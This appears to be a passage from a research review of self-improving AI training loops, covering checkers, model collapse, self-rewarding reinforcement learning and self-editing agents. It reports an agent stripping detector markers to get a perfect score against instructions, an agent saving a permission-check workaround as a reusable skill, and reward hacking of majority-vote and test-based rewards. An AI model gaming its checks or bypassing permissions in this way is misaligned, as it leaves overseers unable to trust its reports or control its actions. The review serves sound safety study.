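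When Liu and colleagues removed the documents from their method, the score of the smaller Qwen model fell from 43.9 to 40.7. The documents were a source of answers as well as varied questions, so this result doesn't show whether the loss of correction or the loss of variety caused the drop.

The document-based answer key is not deterministic. The text is fixed, but the model itself extracts the answer from it and may misread the passage or pick a different answer on another attempt. SPICE still improved all four models more than Python's exact verdicts did. This may be because the documents covered many more subjects, but the result shows that a loop can improve considerably with an answer key that sometimes varies.

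### How accurate a checker must be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how much error a checker can tolerate. A model labels examples as one of two types and gets a share p of them wrong. A checker then accepts right and wrong labels with probabilities φ and ψ, and a new model trains on those it accepts. With unlimited data, the new model matches the best possible classifier if

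p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

Above this threshold it learns the opposite of the truth. The condition means right labels must outnumber wrong ones after filtering, (1 − p)φ > pψ. Without a filter, the limit is 50% wrong labels. A checker that accepts 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones raises the limit to 75%, and one that never accepts a wrong label raises it to 100%.

The checker's decisions in this theorem can involve chance, as long as it accepts right labels often enough relative to wrong ones. But the sharp threshold assumes a simple classifier that pools evidence from unlimited examples. A model that memorises answers to separate questions cannot cancel out its errors this way.

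Selection also works only if there are good candidates to choose from. Feng and colleagues trained a network to compute eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a matrix, and had it produce 50 candidate answers for each matrix. For 60.4% of matrices, at least one candidate was within 1% of the truth. The candidate to which the network assigned the highest probability was that accurate for only 19.2% of matrices, slightly below the 20.2% the network achieved when it produced a single answer. By picking the best candidate, an outside checker could have tripled the accuracy without changing the network.

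A more capable model isn't necessarily a better checker. In an experiment on news summaries written by Llama-2, a successor trained on summaries selected by the stronger Llama-3 performed worse than one trained on summaries Llama-2 selected itself. A checker's usefulness depends on how well it separates the good and bad outputs of the particular model it is checking.

*Beyond Model Collapse* gives a condition for one round of training, but the checker's errors can matter more when training is repeated. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses repeated filtering in linear regression. Whether the filtering improves the model in the short term depends on the number of synthetic samples, the checker's bias and how strictly the checker filters.

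The bell curve of temperatures gives a simple example of the longer run. Suppose the true average is 20 degrees, while the model's forecasts average 23 with a spread of 2. A checker built around the mistaken value of 21 accepts a forecast x with probability exp[−(x − 21)²/8]. It accepts all forecasts of exactly 21 degrees and about 61% of those two degrees away. The accepted forecasts again form a bell curve, and after t rounds its average and variance are

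(23 + 21t)/(1 + t) and 4/(1 + t).

After nine rounds, the average is 21.2 degrees and the variance has fallen from 4 to 0.4. The loop ends up one degree too warm, an improvement on three degrees. A model that started at 20.2 degrees would have become worse.

The same checker greatly reduces random drift. If each round estimates the average from 100 accepted forecasts, and the fitted spread is exact, sampling adds a typical error of about 0.14 degrees after 50 rounds, compared with 1.26 degrees in the closed loop. A stable loop can still settle on the wrong value, and this one also loses its variety.

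### Correcting outputs instead of rejecting them

A filter can only choose among outputs the model already produces. The method in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (Gillman et al., 2024) instead changes each synthetic example to make it more realistic before the next model trains on it. In theory, this makes training exponentially more stable and reduces its variance.

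One experiment used a physics simulator to correct the output of a model that generates human movements from written descriptions. Without correction, the generated figures increasingly floated above the floor or sank through it, and sometimes made movements unrelated to the description. With correction, the movements were better and training avoided collapse even at a high ratio of synthetic to real data.

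The improvement in matching the descriptions was presumably indirect, since the laws of physics don't determine whether a figure should wave or sit down. Corrected examples may keep the whole model closer to real movement. The loop still included real data, which may also have helped, so the experiment doesn't show that the simulator would be enough on its own.

### Variety still shrinks

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers often makes a language model's output much less varied. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy fell during training both for the model's responses and for its predictions of the prompts. It fell faster for prompts from the subject the model was training on. The models whose entropy fell furthest were also the most poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence was a worse guide to whether they were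 right. This is evidence that the loss of variety is not just a harmless result of learning correct answers.

Learning a correct answer doesn't always reduce entropy. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 10% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. Its entropy is 0.47 bits. Entropy rises to 1 bit when the model is right 50% of the time, then falls to 0.08 bits when it is right 99% of the time. Consistent with this, *PEAR* (2025), which uses entropy to shorten a model's reasoning, cites an analysis by Ganqu Cui and colleagues showing that entropy falls when training reinforces outputs that are already likely and score above average.

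Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve that relates a model's benchmark score R to its entropy H during training,

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where a and b are positive constants for a particular model and task. The score rises as entropy falls and reaches its ceiling, b − a, when no entropy is left. With made-up values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, a fall in entropy from 0.5 to 0 would raise the score from 0.37 to 0.50, and further training of the same kind would add nothing. The curve describes runs that made no special effort to preserve entropy, so it is not a law that every checked loop must follow.

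Efforts to keep a model's outputs varied may help if rare solutions matter. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy was high at words that direct an argument, such as "because" and "however", and when models checked their own work or tried unusual solutions. The paper proposes adding a limited bonus for entropy to the training signal. Like a uniform reservoir, the bonus adds variety, but correction still has to come from the checker.

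### New solutions or more reliable old ones

Training with an external checker may teach a model to solve new problems, or only make it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue and colleagues tried to tell these effects apart in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training teaches the model to solve new problems, it should still solve more problems than the original model when both have many attempts.

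They found that the original models already produced correct answers within 128 or 1,024 attempts, so training had mostly raised the probability of solutions the models could already produce. For example, a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. If training raises the 1% to 50%, a single-attempt test shows a large gain, even though the model could already solve the problem.

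With enough attempts, a model can guess a numerical answer without valid reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore checked some mathematical solutions by hand and included programming tasks, where a lucky guess is much less likely to pass the tests.

Nvidia researchers reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). After much longer reinforcement learning, their model solved some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had. The two results are compatible if short training makes existing solutions more likely and longer training gradually builds on them. A solution with a one-in-a-million chance would hardly ever appear among eight samples, but success on easier problems could make it more likely.

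The gains from Absolute Zero and SPICE don't show whether the models found new solutions or just became more reliable at producing ones they could already find, because both projects mostly scored one answer per problem. This distinction matters less for stability, but a loop that only makes existing abilities more reliable must eventually run out of improvements.

### Passing the test without doing the task

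Tests usually cover only some of the inputs a program might receive, so a program can pass them by listing the expected answers instead of computing them. Zhao and colleagues guarded against this by showing the model half of the examples and testing its program on the rest, where a list of memorised answers would fail.

Selecting solutions that pass the tests can make even a rare trick dominant. Suppose honest solutions are initially ten times as common as a trick that exploits a gap in the tests. The trick always passes, but honest solutions sometimes contain mistakes and pass only 60% of the time. Each round of selection multiplies the ratio of trick solutions to honest ones by 1/0.6. The measured pass rate rises every round, and by the fifth round the trick is more common than honest solutions.

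Zhao and colleagues argue that feedback from a real environment helps to avoid the reward hacking seen with learned judges. That is plausible when the feedback comes from running a program in Python, because the model cannot change the program's output by sounding convincing. Reward hacking is still possible if the tests leave out part of the intended task, and it is even easier if the agent can edit its own tests.

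### Independence, accuracy, coverage and determinism

A reference is independent if the model's current state doesn't determine its verdicts. It is accurate if those verdicts are usually right, and it has good coverage if it can judge everything that matters for the task. The rules of Go are independent and accurate, but cover only Go. Even a flawless proof checker can accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem if someone mistranslated the original question.

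A checker that is another language model can be more or less independent of the model it checks. Zenil and colleagues compared how 26 language models predicted simple sequences of digits and isolated the part of their behaviour that no mixture of the generating rules could explain. This part correlated at 0.47 between models of the same family and 0.29 between models of different families. The researchers chose this comparison after running another one, so the result is only suggestive. If the result holds more generally, even a checker from a different developer would share some of a model's mistakes.

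Determinism is the least important of the four for stability. Backgammon depends on dice, so the better player sometimes loses, yet Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon mastered it through self-play in the 1990s. The dice give neither side an advantage, so luck averages out over many games. Similarly, if a thermometer has random errors of one degree but no bias, the average of 100 independent readings is accurate to about 0.1 degrees.

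Absolute Zero requires programs to be deterministic. Zhao and colleagues adopted this restriction to keep the checking simple, and they hope to relax it. Their test for determinism is approximate. They run each program twice and compare the results, so a program that returns heads or tails at random would pass half the time.

Consistent errors do more harm than random ones. Suppose a model gets half of its yes-or-no questions right, and two checkers are each right 90% of the time. The first checker makes its mistakes at random across all the questions, so selection multiplies the odds of a right answer by nine each round, and accuracy rises to 90%, 98.8% and 99.9% over three rounds. The second is always wrong on the same tenth of the questions and always right on the rest. On that tenth, it rejects every right answer and accepts every wrong one, so after one round the model gets all of those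 questions wrong, including those it used to get right half the time, and all the others right. Its accuracy stays at 90% however long the loop runs.

Finding the faulty checker's error requires a separate reference that doesn't share it, such as a direct measurement or a test written from a different specification. Running the checker again would not expose the error, because it would return the same result.

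## Experiments in which the model judges itself

Training a model on its own judgments of its outputs often raises accuracy, even though the model is not an independent judge. The gain is sometimes almost as large as from training on correct answers, but in longer runs the gains usually level off or reverse.

### The gap between generating and judging

Recognising a good answer can be easier than producing one. For example, finding the factors of a large number may take a long search, but checking them takes one multiplication. If language models also judge answers better than they produce them, a model could improve by generating many answers, discarding those it rates poorly and training on the rest.

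*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this advantage the generation-verification gap. It is the average quality of a model's outputs after the model filters them, minus the average quality before. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, and accepts 60% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Half of the accepted answers are then right, so the gap is 10 percentage points.

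The researchers sampled 128 responses per question from several families of models. On trivia questions, Qwen-2 models were right up to 41% of the time, but filtering their own answers raised accuracy by less than one point. This makes sense because a model that has not learned a fact has no easier way to check it than to recall it. On small sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 8.8%, and filtering its own answers raised that to about 26%. Smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing from filtering, even though checking a completed grid is much simpler than filling one in, so an easily checked task helps only if the model can do the checking.

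Song and colleagues then repeated the cycle of filtering and training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. The two smaller models improved in the first round partly by learning the required answer format. The researchers point out that earlier self-rewarding models, which score their own responses and train on the preferred ones, had also levelled off quickly. When the researchers asked models to rate their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10.

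Repeated filtering also reduced the variety of the model's answers. The 7-billion-parameter model became more likely to solve a problem when given a few attempts but less likely to solve it when given many. It had apparently stopped producing some correct answers that it used to produce occasionally, perhaps because its filter wrongly rejected them.

### How sharpening can help or harm

By a basic result in information theory, processing a model's outputs cannot create information about the truth that the model did not already contain. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that self-training can still help, because some of that information is hard to use. A model can easily calculate the probability of a given response, but finding its most probable response may require an impractically long search. The researchers' explanation is that sharpening,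 which trains a model to favor responses it already rates highly, helps by building the results of such a search into the weights.

In one version, training maximises the model's own score r(y) for a response y, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model Q. If γ is the strength of the penalty, the best successor is

R(y) ∝ Q(y) exp[r(y)/γ].

When the score is log Q(y), the successor's probabilities are proportional to Q(y) raised to the power 1 + 1/γ, which has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature. With γ = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them so they add up to 1.

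If a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, a single answer is usually wrong, but the most common of many answers is almost always right. Sharpening makes the model more likely to give that most common answer on a single try.

| Round | Leading answer | Each other answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10% | 2.52 bits |
| 1 | 72.7% | 4.5% | 1.55 bits |
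| 2 | 97.7% | 0.4% | 0.22 bits |

If the leading answer is wrong, the table is the same, but the right answer falls from 10% to 0.4%. Majority voting entrenches the error in the same way. Entropy falls by 2.3 bits whether the model is improving or getting worse.

The second round goes further than the first because the sharpened model replaces the original as both the judge and the reference for the penalty. If the original model kept both roles, the leading answer would stay at 72.7% no matter how many rounds followed.

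Sharpening therefore helps only if a model's more probable responses tend to be better. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks by sampling 50 responses and choosing the most probable one. This often gave higher accuracy than building one response from the most probable token at each step. But more probable responses did not tend to be better for the network that computed eigenvalues.

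### Why the gains should level off

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this process with two equations. The solver's uncertainty, U_s, is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to a response it samples. The verifier's uncertainty, U_v, is the same average for responses that the model selects from several candidates. If G is the difference U_s − U_v, and g is the difference at which learning stops, their equations can be written as

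dU_s/dt = −a(G − g) and dU_v/dt = −c(G − g),

where a and c are rates of improvement. Subtracting the second from the first gives

dG/dt = −(a − c)(G − g).

If a is larger than c, the solver catches up with the verifier. The difference between them shrinks exponentially, and improvement slows with it. For example, let the solver's uncertainty, U_s, start at 10 and the verifier's, U_v, at 8, with a = 0.3, c = 0.1 and g = 0. U_s falls three times as fast as U_v, so the two meet at 7. After ten epochs, or passes through the training questions, about 86% of the possible improvement has happened.

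Saturation thus follows from the assumption that a model's answering improves faster than its judging. If its judging improved faster instead (c larger than a), the gap would widen and improvement would accelerate, as Good imagined, at least until an uncertainty reached zero. Sun and colleagues chose the equations to describe observed behaviour and did not derive them from how networks learn.

Several small models trained for ten epochs. Accuracy on the training questions rose from 30% to 45% for Phi-4-mini on the MATH benchmark, and from 63% to 89% for Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K. Exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in Phi-4-mini's uncertainty. This is only modest support for an exponential trend, because many other curves that level off would fit ten points about as well. Uncertainty is also a risky measure of ability, since a model that always gave the same wrong answer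 would have no uncertainty.

The researchers also replaced some of the selected responses with responses from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. On average, this raised Llama's accuracy on MATH by 3.4 points more than self-training alone. On GSM8K it lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. DeepSeek-V3 answered 91% of those questions correctly, barely more than the self-trained Llama, so Llama had little to learn from it.

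### Majority votes and confidence as rewards

Reinforcement learning can use the model's own judgement as the reward. Most commonly, the model answers each question several times, and an answer earns 1 if it matches the most frequent answer and 0 if it doesn't. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) applies this to test questions whose correct answers the model never sees. R-Zero trains two copies of a model, one to write questions and one to answer them, and uses the same reward for the copy that answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the copy that writes questions is rewarded for pushing the other's confidence towards 50%, and penalised for repetition. Such questions leave room for learning, but the most frequent answer is probably a less reliable label when it gets about half the votes than when it gets nearly all of them.

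*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, this reward drives the probability of the leading answer towards 1 whether or not it is correct. Many training methods also subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divide the result by the group's standard deviation. If a fraction v of the answers agree, each of them then receives √[(1 − v)/v], and each dissenting answer receives −√[v/(1 − v)]. When 15 of 16 answers agree, the majority answers get about 0.26 each and the dissenting one gets −3.87. The penalty on dissent grows as agreement rises, which *JURY-RL* (2026) identifies as a cause of falling entropy.

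Other methods reward confidence directly. He et al. list several measures of confidence, including low entropy at each token, the probability of the whole response, and "self-certainty", which is the average KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the model's next-token distribution. The original weather model has a self-certainty of 0.08 bits. Raising "sun" to 90% and lowering the other two to 5% each increases it to 1.35 bits, regardless of the actual weather. Rewarding the probability of the whole response also favours short responses. If every token has a probability of 90%, a ten-token response has a probability of 35%, and a hundred-token response about 0.003%.

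The early gains can still be large. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that TTRL raised the accuracy of a 64-answer majority vote from 66.4% to 85.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. After training, single answers were right more often than the original majority vote. Sharpening the model's answers to each question separately could not achieve that, because at best every single answer would match the original vote.

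Wilson and colleagues attribute the extra improvement to the model using the same weights for every question. Each training step combines the updates from many questions, and a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answer. If wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel out, while updates toward correct reasoning that works on many questions add up.

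Researchers tested how label errors affect training by corrupting correct labels. When they flipped 20% of the labels at random, the expected direction of training did not change. When they instead chose which 20% to flip according to response length, the cosine between the new direction and the correct one fell from 1 to 0.29. When they flipped about 30% by length, training pointed slightly away from the correct direction. On five models, the errors from majority voting behaved like the random errors.

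This is the strongest case for learning without an external verifier, because it explains how a model can correct answers that its own majority vote gets wrong. Before a 20-step training run, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After the run, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation would produce, although the model had not trained on these problems.

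Training on true answers still produced a better model. On all of MATH-500, it raised the accuracy of single answers by 26.2 points, compared with 23.7 for training on the model's own majority vote. It raised the accuracy of the majority of 64 answers by 9.9 points, compared with 2.6. Self-judgement therefore provided nearly all of the improvement in consistency but only about a quarter of the improvement in the vote's accuracy. These runs were short and used a single model, and errors had already begun to accumulate slightly faster than independent random errors would.

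### When accuracy rises and then collapses

In longer runs, accuracy can rise and then collapse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote, with 16 questions per step and 32 answers to each. When the model trained on DAPO, a collection of 17,398 mathematics problems, its accuracy on separate tests roughly doubled, peaking after about 400 to 600 steps. At its peak, it reached about 75% of the final performance of a model trained on true answers. Its accuracy then collapsed, while the other model kept improving gradually.

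The collapse coincided with a sudden rise in the model's self-assigned reward. For almost any question, the model produced a string of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, which earned the maximum reward for agreement. The text had high entropy even though the answers barely varied, so a check on token entropy alone could have suggested that the model was becoming more diverse.

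The short runs by Wilson and colleagues do not contradict this, because they may have ended before a collapse could develop. Those runs generated about 82,000 answers, while the peak on DAPO came after at least 205,000. The comparison is rough because the models and batch sizes differed.

He et al. found that accuracy rose and then fell with every self-generated reward they tested. The timing depended mainly on the original model rather than on the training settings. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), training by majority vote led the model to produce short outputs and answer "0", even when its preceding reasoning was correct. Rewarding low entropy instead made it repeat a few tokens until the response reached its length limit.

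Collapse also depends on the number of questions. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that training was stable with 128 or fewer questions but consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more. More data usually helps, so this pattern needs an explanation.

Ding's explanation starts with many yes-or-no questions, half leaning towards yes and half towards no. Some of the model's parameters each affect only one question, while one shared parameter pushes all the answers in the same direction. With more questions, each one comes up less often, so the model takes longer to settle on its answer. The shared parameter still changes at every step, which gives a small accidental preference for yes or no more time to grow, and it can eventually determine the answer to every question.

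In simulations, collapse began when c²NL exceeded about 2.6, where N is the number of questions, c is the influence of the shared parameter, and L is larger when the model is less certain at the start. For example, L is about 0.51 if the model initially favours one answer to each question by 62% to 38% and each vote counts three answers. With a made-up value of 0.1 for c, collapse would then begin at about 500 questions, and doubling c would lower that threshold to about 130. If the favoured answer to every question starts above 79%, small shared preferences shrink and the mathematical model predicts no collapse.

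Ding also trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism in that network, but the theory's predictions for individual runs were right no more often than predicting collapse every time.

This mechanism also suggests that wrong votes should cancel only when each error is specific to its question. If the model has a habit such as always answering "0", it makes the same error on every question, and a larger batch reinforces the habit.

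Chance can affect which answer wins even without a shared habit. If the right answer has a probability of 45% and one wrong answer has 55%, the right answer wins 43% of three-way votes, and a few early wins can put it ahead. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes majority-vote training as a race between leading answers whose outcome is random even when the training steps are small. Separate runs of the same model could therefore settle on different answers.

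### What delays the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues found that they could use a small labelled test set to stop training near peak performance. They set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, and performance on these peaked at close to the same point in training as performance on their other tests. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also prevented reward hacking through three passes over the data. They could select these problems without knowing the correct answers by choosing the ones where the largest share of the model's answers agreed.

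In another experiment, the original model supplied all the majority labels, which stayed fixed during training. Training was much more stable than with updated labels, and performance was comparable. However, Wilson and colleagues report that labels from the frozen model were nearly as accurate as current ones but reproduced much less of the update that true answers would give. Fixed labels may therefore prevent runaway agreement but slow learning.

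Other methods try to make agreement harder to exploit. *Co-rewarding* compares the model's answers across rephrased versions of each question, and its training remained stable where three other self-rewarding methods collapsed. Agreement between rephrasings still does not show that an answer is correct, since a model that always answered "0" would agree with itself perfectly. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proposes updating the model only on its reasoning, not the text of its final answer. It concludes from a theoretical analysis that this removes the pressure towards a single shared answer.

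However, preventing one form of collapse may not prevent others. Ding added a bonus for using different answers across the batch. This stopped the transformer from giving every question the same answer, but the instability reappeared as another pattern shared between questions, and accuracy still suffered.

Restoring exploration after a collapse can also be harder than maintaining it. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) trained models by majority vote on 64 questions while gradually changing an exploration coefficient between 0.3 and 1.0. In one pair of runs, collapsed models recovered only when the coefficient was 0.207 and 0.158 higher than it had been when they collapsed. A developer who waits for collapse before encouraging exploration may therefore need a higher setting than one who acts earlier.

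### The anchors that remain

Most of these loops still use some outside input. People wrote the DAPO questions, which provide variety and keep the model working on real mathematics. But the questions can't correct the model unless they come with answers, and the collapse on DAPO shows that good questions alone are not enough to keep training stable. R-Zero lacks even this input because the model writes the questions too.

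The pretrained model is a more important anchor, as it probably was in the loop that restarted from OPT-125m's original weights. Here, a majority vote can be right because of methods the model learned in pretraining. A frozen copy of the model can also provide the labels, but then its mistakes don't change.

A penalty for moving away from the pretrained model also preserves some of that information, depending on the penalty's strength. In the idealised formula above, a majority reward of 1 multiplies an answer's odds by e^(1/γ). With γ = 1, a leading answer at 40% would settle at about 64%. With γ = 0.001, the multiplier is e^1000, so the penalty has effectively no influence. Shafayat and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.001, which did not prevent collapse. Their training applied the penalty differently from the formula, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

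Early stopping uses correct answers from outside, but it provides very little information, since choosing between 64 saved versions of a model conveys at most six bits. That can still be enough to separate a useful model from a collapsed one. Stopping at the peak preserves the gains already made but doesn't give the model a way to keep improving.

### Repeated revision without training

A model can also review its own answer repeatedly while its weights stay fixed. *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 144 sequences of ten rounds each, using arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection tasks. In half of the sequences, the models received only their previous output and an instruction to improve it. In the other half, they also received one outside check, such as a calculation or a fact, at the third round.

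Without the check, the answers stagnated. The average edit distance, which measures how much the text changed between rounds, fell from 0.193 early on to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. The decline was 84% for Claude, 59% for GPT-4o-mini and 37% for Gemini. Accuracy on arithmetic and coding stayed the same or fell slightly, and character-level entropy, a measure of the text's variety, barely changed.

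DeVilling interprets this as a structural limit on reasoning without outside information, but the evidence is too weak to establish that. The prompt told the models not to add new information except at the outside check, which encouraged them to stop making substantial changes. Edits can also get smaller because a draft is nearly finished, although the persistent wrong answers suggest that this was not the only reason. Only 9 of the 24 GPT-4o-mini sequences without an outside check reached a plateau by the study's main threshold.

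After the outside check, the edit distance rose by 28%, from 0.148 to 0.190. Edit distance measures how much the text changed, not whether it became more accurate. Adding new text to the prompt might cause more editing even if that text were irrelevant or false, and the study had no comparison that could rule this out. The study also has a single author and tested three small models at one sampling temperature.

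Other research makes the general pattern more plausible. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites earlier findings that the gains from Self-Refine, a method of repeated self-critique, levelled off after a few rounds, and that revision without outside feedback often made reasoning worse.

These results don't show what would happen if a model were trained on its own revisions. In the Mirror Loop experiment, the model's weights were the same in the tenth round as in the first, and a new conversation would start without any of the earlier text. Errors could therefore accumulate within a sequence of revisions but could not pass to a later model.

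## Systems that edit their own code, prompts or memory

An AI agent is a language model together with the program that runs it, including its instructions, its tools and any notes it keeps between tasks. An agent can rewrite this program while the model's weights stay the same. Typically the agent proposes a change, a test compares the new version with the old one, and the system keeps or discards the change.

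Systems that edit their own code, prompts or memory avoid the sampling error that drives decay in retraining loops, because computers copy files exactly. A tool that is never edited is the same after a hundred generations. Developers can also keep old versions and restore them.

An edit that makes a system worse can still pass a test by chance. Suppose an agent solves 40% of tasks and an edit lowers its true success rate to 38%. If each version makes 60 independent attempts, the worse one scores higher more than a third of the time. If the system then keeps the edit, later versions inherit the flaw.

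An error can spread once an agent saves it for reuse. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two coding agents that get around a permission check. One does so once and keeps no record of it, while the other saves the workaround as a reusable skill, earns a high score, and uses the skill again in later work. A model trained on that work may learn the same shortcut and would then keep it even if the original skill were deleted. If the error is in the part of the agent that reads test results or chooses between solutions, it also affects which edits the agent makes next.

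### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a score on a programming benchmark.

The first agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. In each of 80 iterations, the system picked a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examined the logs of its benchmark attempts, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The resulting agent joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

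On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python software projects, the best agent solved 50% of tasks, up from 20% for the first. The improvements included replacing a specific piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file, and making several attempts and having a model choose the best.

The second benchmark, Polyglot, covers several programming languages. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that the system used for selection, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain nearly a third smaller. Picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates progress, and some edits may have suited those 50 tasks in particular.

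Tests that played no part in the selection are better evidence.

| Benchmark used for selection | Later test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Most of these gains are too large to be due to chance. The last is only about one standard error if the test used 200 tasks, as the other SWE-bench comparisons did.

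The archive helped because the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. Progress was weaker when the system always edited its latest version, and also when the original agent wrote all the edits. The second comparison suggests that better agents also made better edits, the feedback that Good's argument depends on. But the language model, the benchmark and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed, and 80 iterations cannot show whether the gains would continue.

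### How it gamed a test

In a separate experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in its agents. When its input was very long, Claude sometimes made up a tool call and its result, such as a report that all tests had passed, without running anything.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's program add special markers to the record of every real tool call. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. The score was an average over three programming tasks and ranged from 0 to 2.

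One agent scored 1.67 by legitimate means. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it had removed the markers the detector relied on, despite an instruction not to change them. The fault remained, but the detector could no longer find it.

The agent could not see or change the detector's code, but it could edit code that the detector's evidence passed through. An evaluator is not independent if the system it evaluates can change its evidence. Hiding the detection code made this kind of gaming less common but did not eliminate it.

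### Fixed and changing evaluators

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve separates the evaluator more strictly from the code being tested. A user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, and language models propose edits. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) explains that only a designated block of code changes, while the simulation and scoring stay fixed. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that only high-ranking, correct programs return to the database. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, also keeps weak agents that can still edit code. AlphaEvolve usually evolves programs for other tasks, not its own code, although its reported uses include making language-model training more efficient, according to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026).

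Self-editing works well when a computer can check the answer exactly. AlphaEvolve searched for ways to multiply matrices of 54 sizes with fewer multiplications. It matched the best known result for 38 sizes and improved on it for 14, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026).

A fixed evaluator can still be noisy or incomplete. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design detectors and ran each candidate with several random seeds to reduce noise. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) searched using ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, then recomputed the final result exactly with a separate program. People may also revise the evaluator between runs. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent months finding constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid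 solutions, so the search received outside correction from them as well as from its automated scores.

Newer systems let more of the improvement process change. Hyperagents, a 2026 system described in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants. Both features can work with a fixed test.

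R-Zero's evaluator changes because the current model's majority vote supplies the labels. Researchers detected the model's later decline by testing every round on the same held-out problems.

Developers can separate a change in the system from a change in its evaluator by saving old versions of both. Write J₀ and J_t for the original and current evaluators, and A₀ and A_t for the original and current agents. The rise in the reported score is then

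J_t(A_t) − J₀(A₀) = [J₀(A_t) − J₀(A₀)] + [J_t(A_t) − J₀(A_t)].

The first bracket is the change in the agent as the original evaluator measures it. The second is evaluator drift. Suppose that rescoring gives these results:

| | Original evaluator | Current evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 60 | 72 |
| Current agent | 62 | 75 |

The loop's reported score rose from 60 to 75, but the agent improved by only 2 points on the original evaluator and 3 on the current one. Most of the rise came from the evaluator becoming more lenient. If the current evaluator had instead given the original agent 60, the agent would have gained 15 points on that evaluator and still only 2 on the original. The two evaluators would then have different standards for what counts as better, and only an outside reference could show which was right.

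A fair comparison should run every version on the same tasks several times with the same language model. Rescoring still cannot detect every failure. For example, the detector that relied on markers would have given the same perfect score on every rerun. Gong and colleagues distinguish evaluator drift from the distortion that a fixed but biased evaluator can cause.

### Losing safety while gaining skill

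In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether self-improvement makes agents less safe. They examined changes to an agent's model weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

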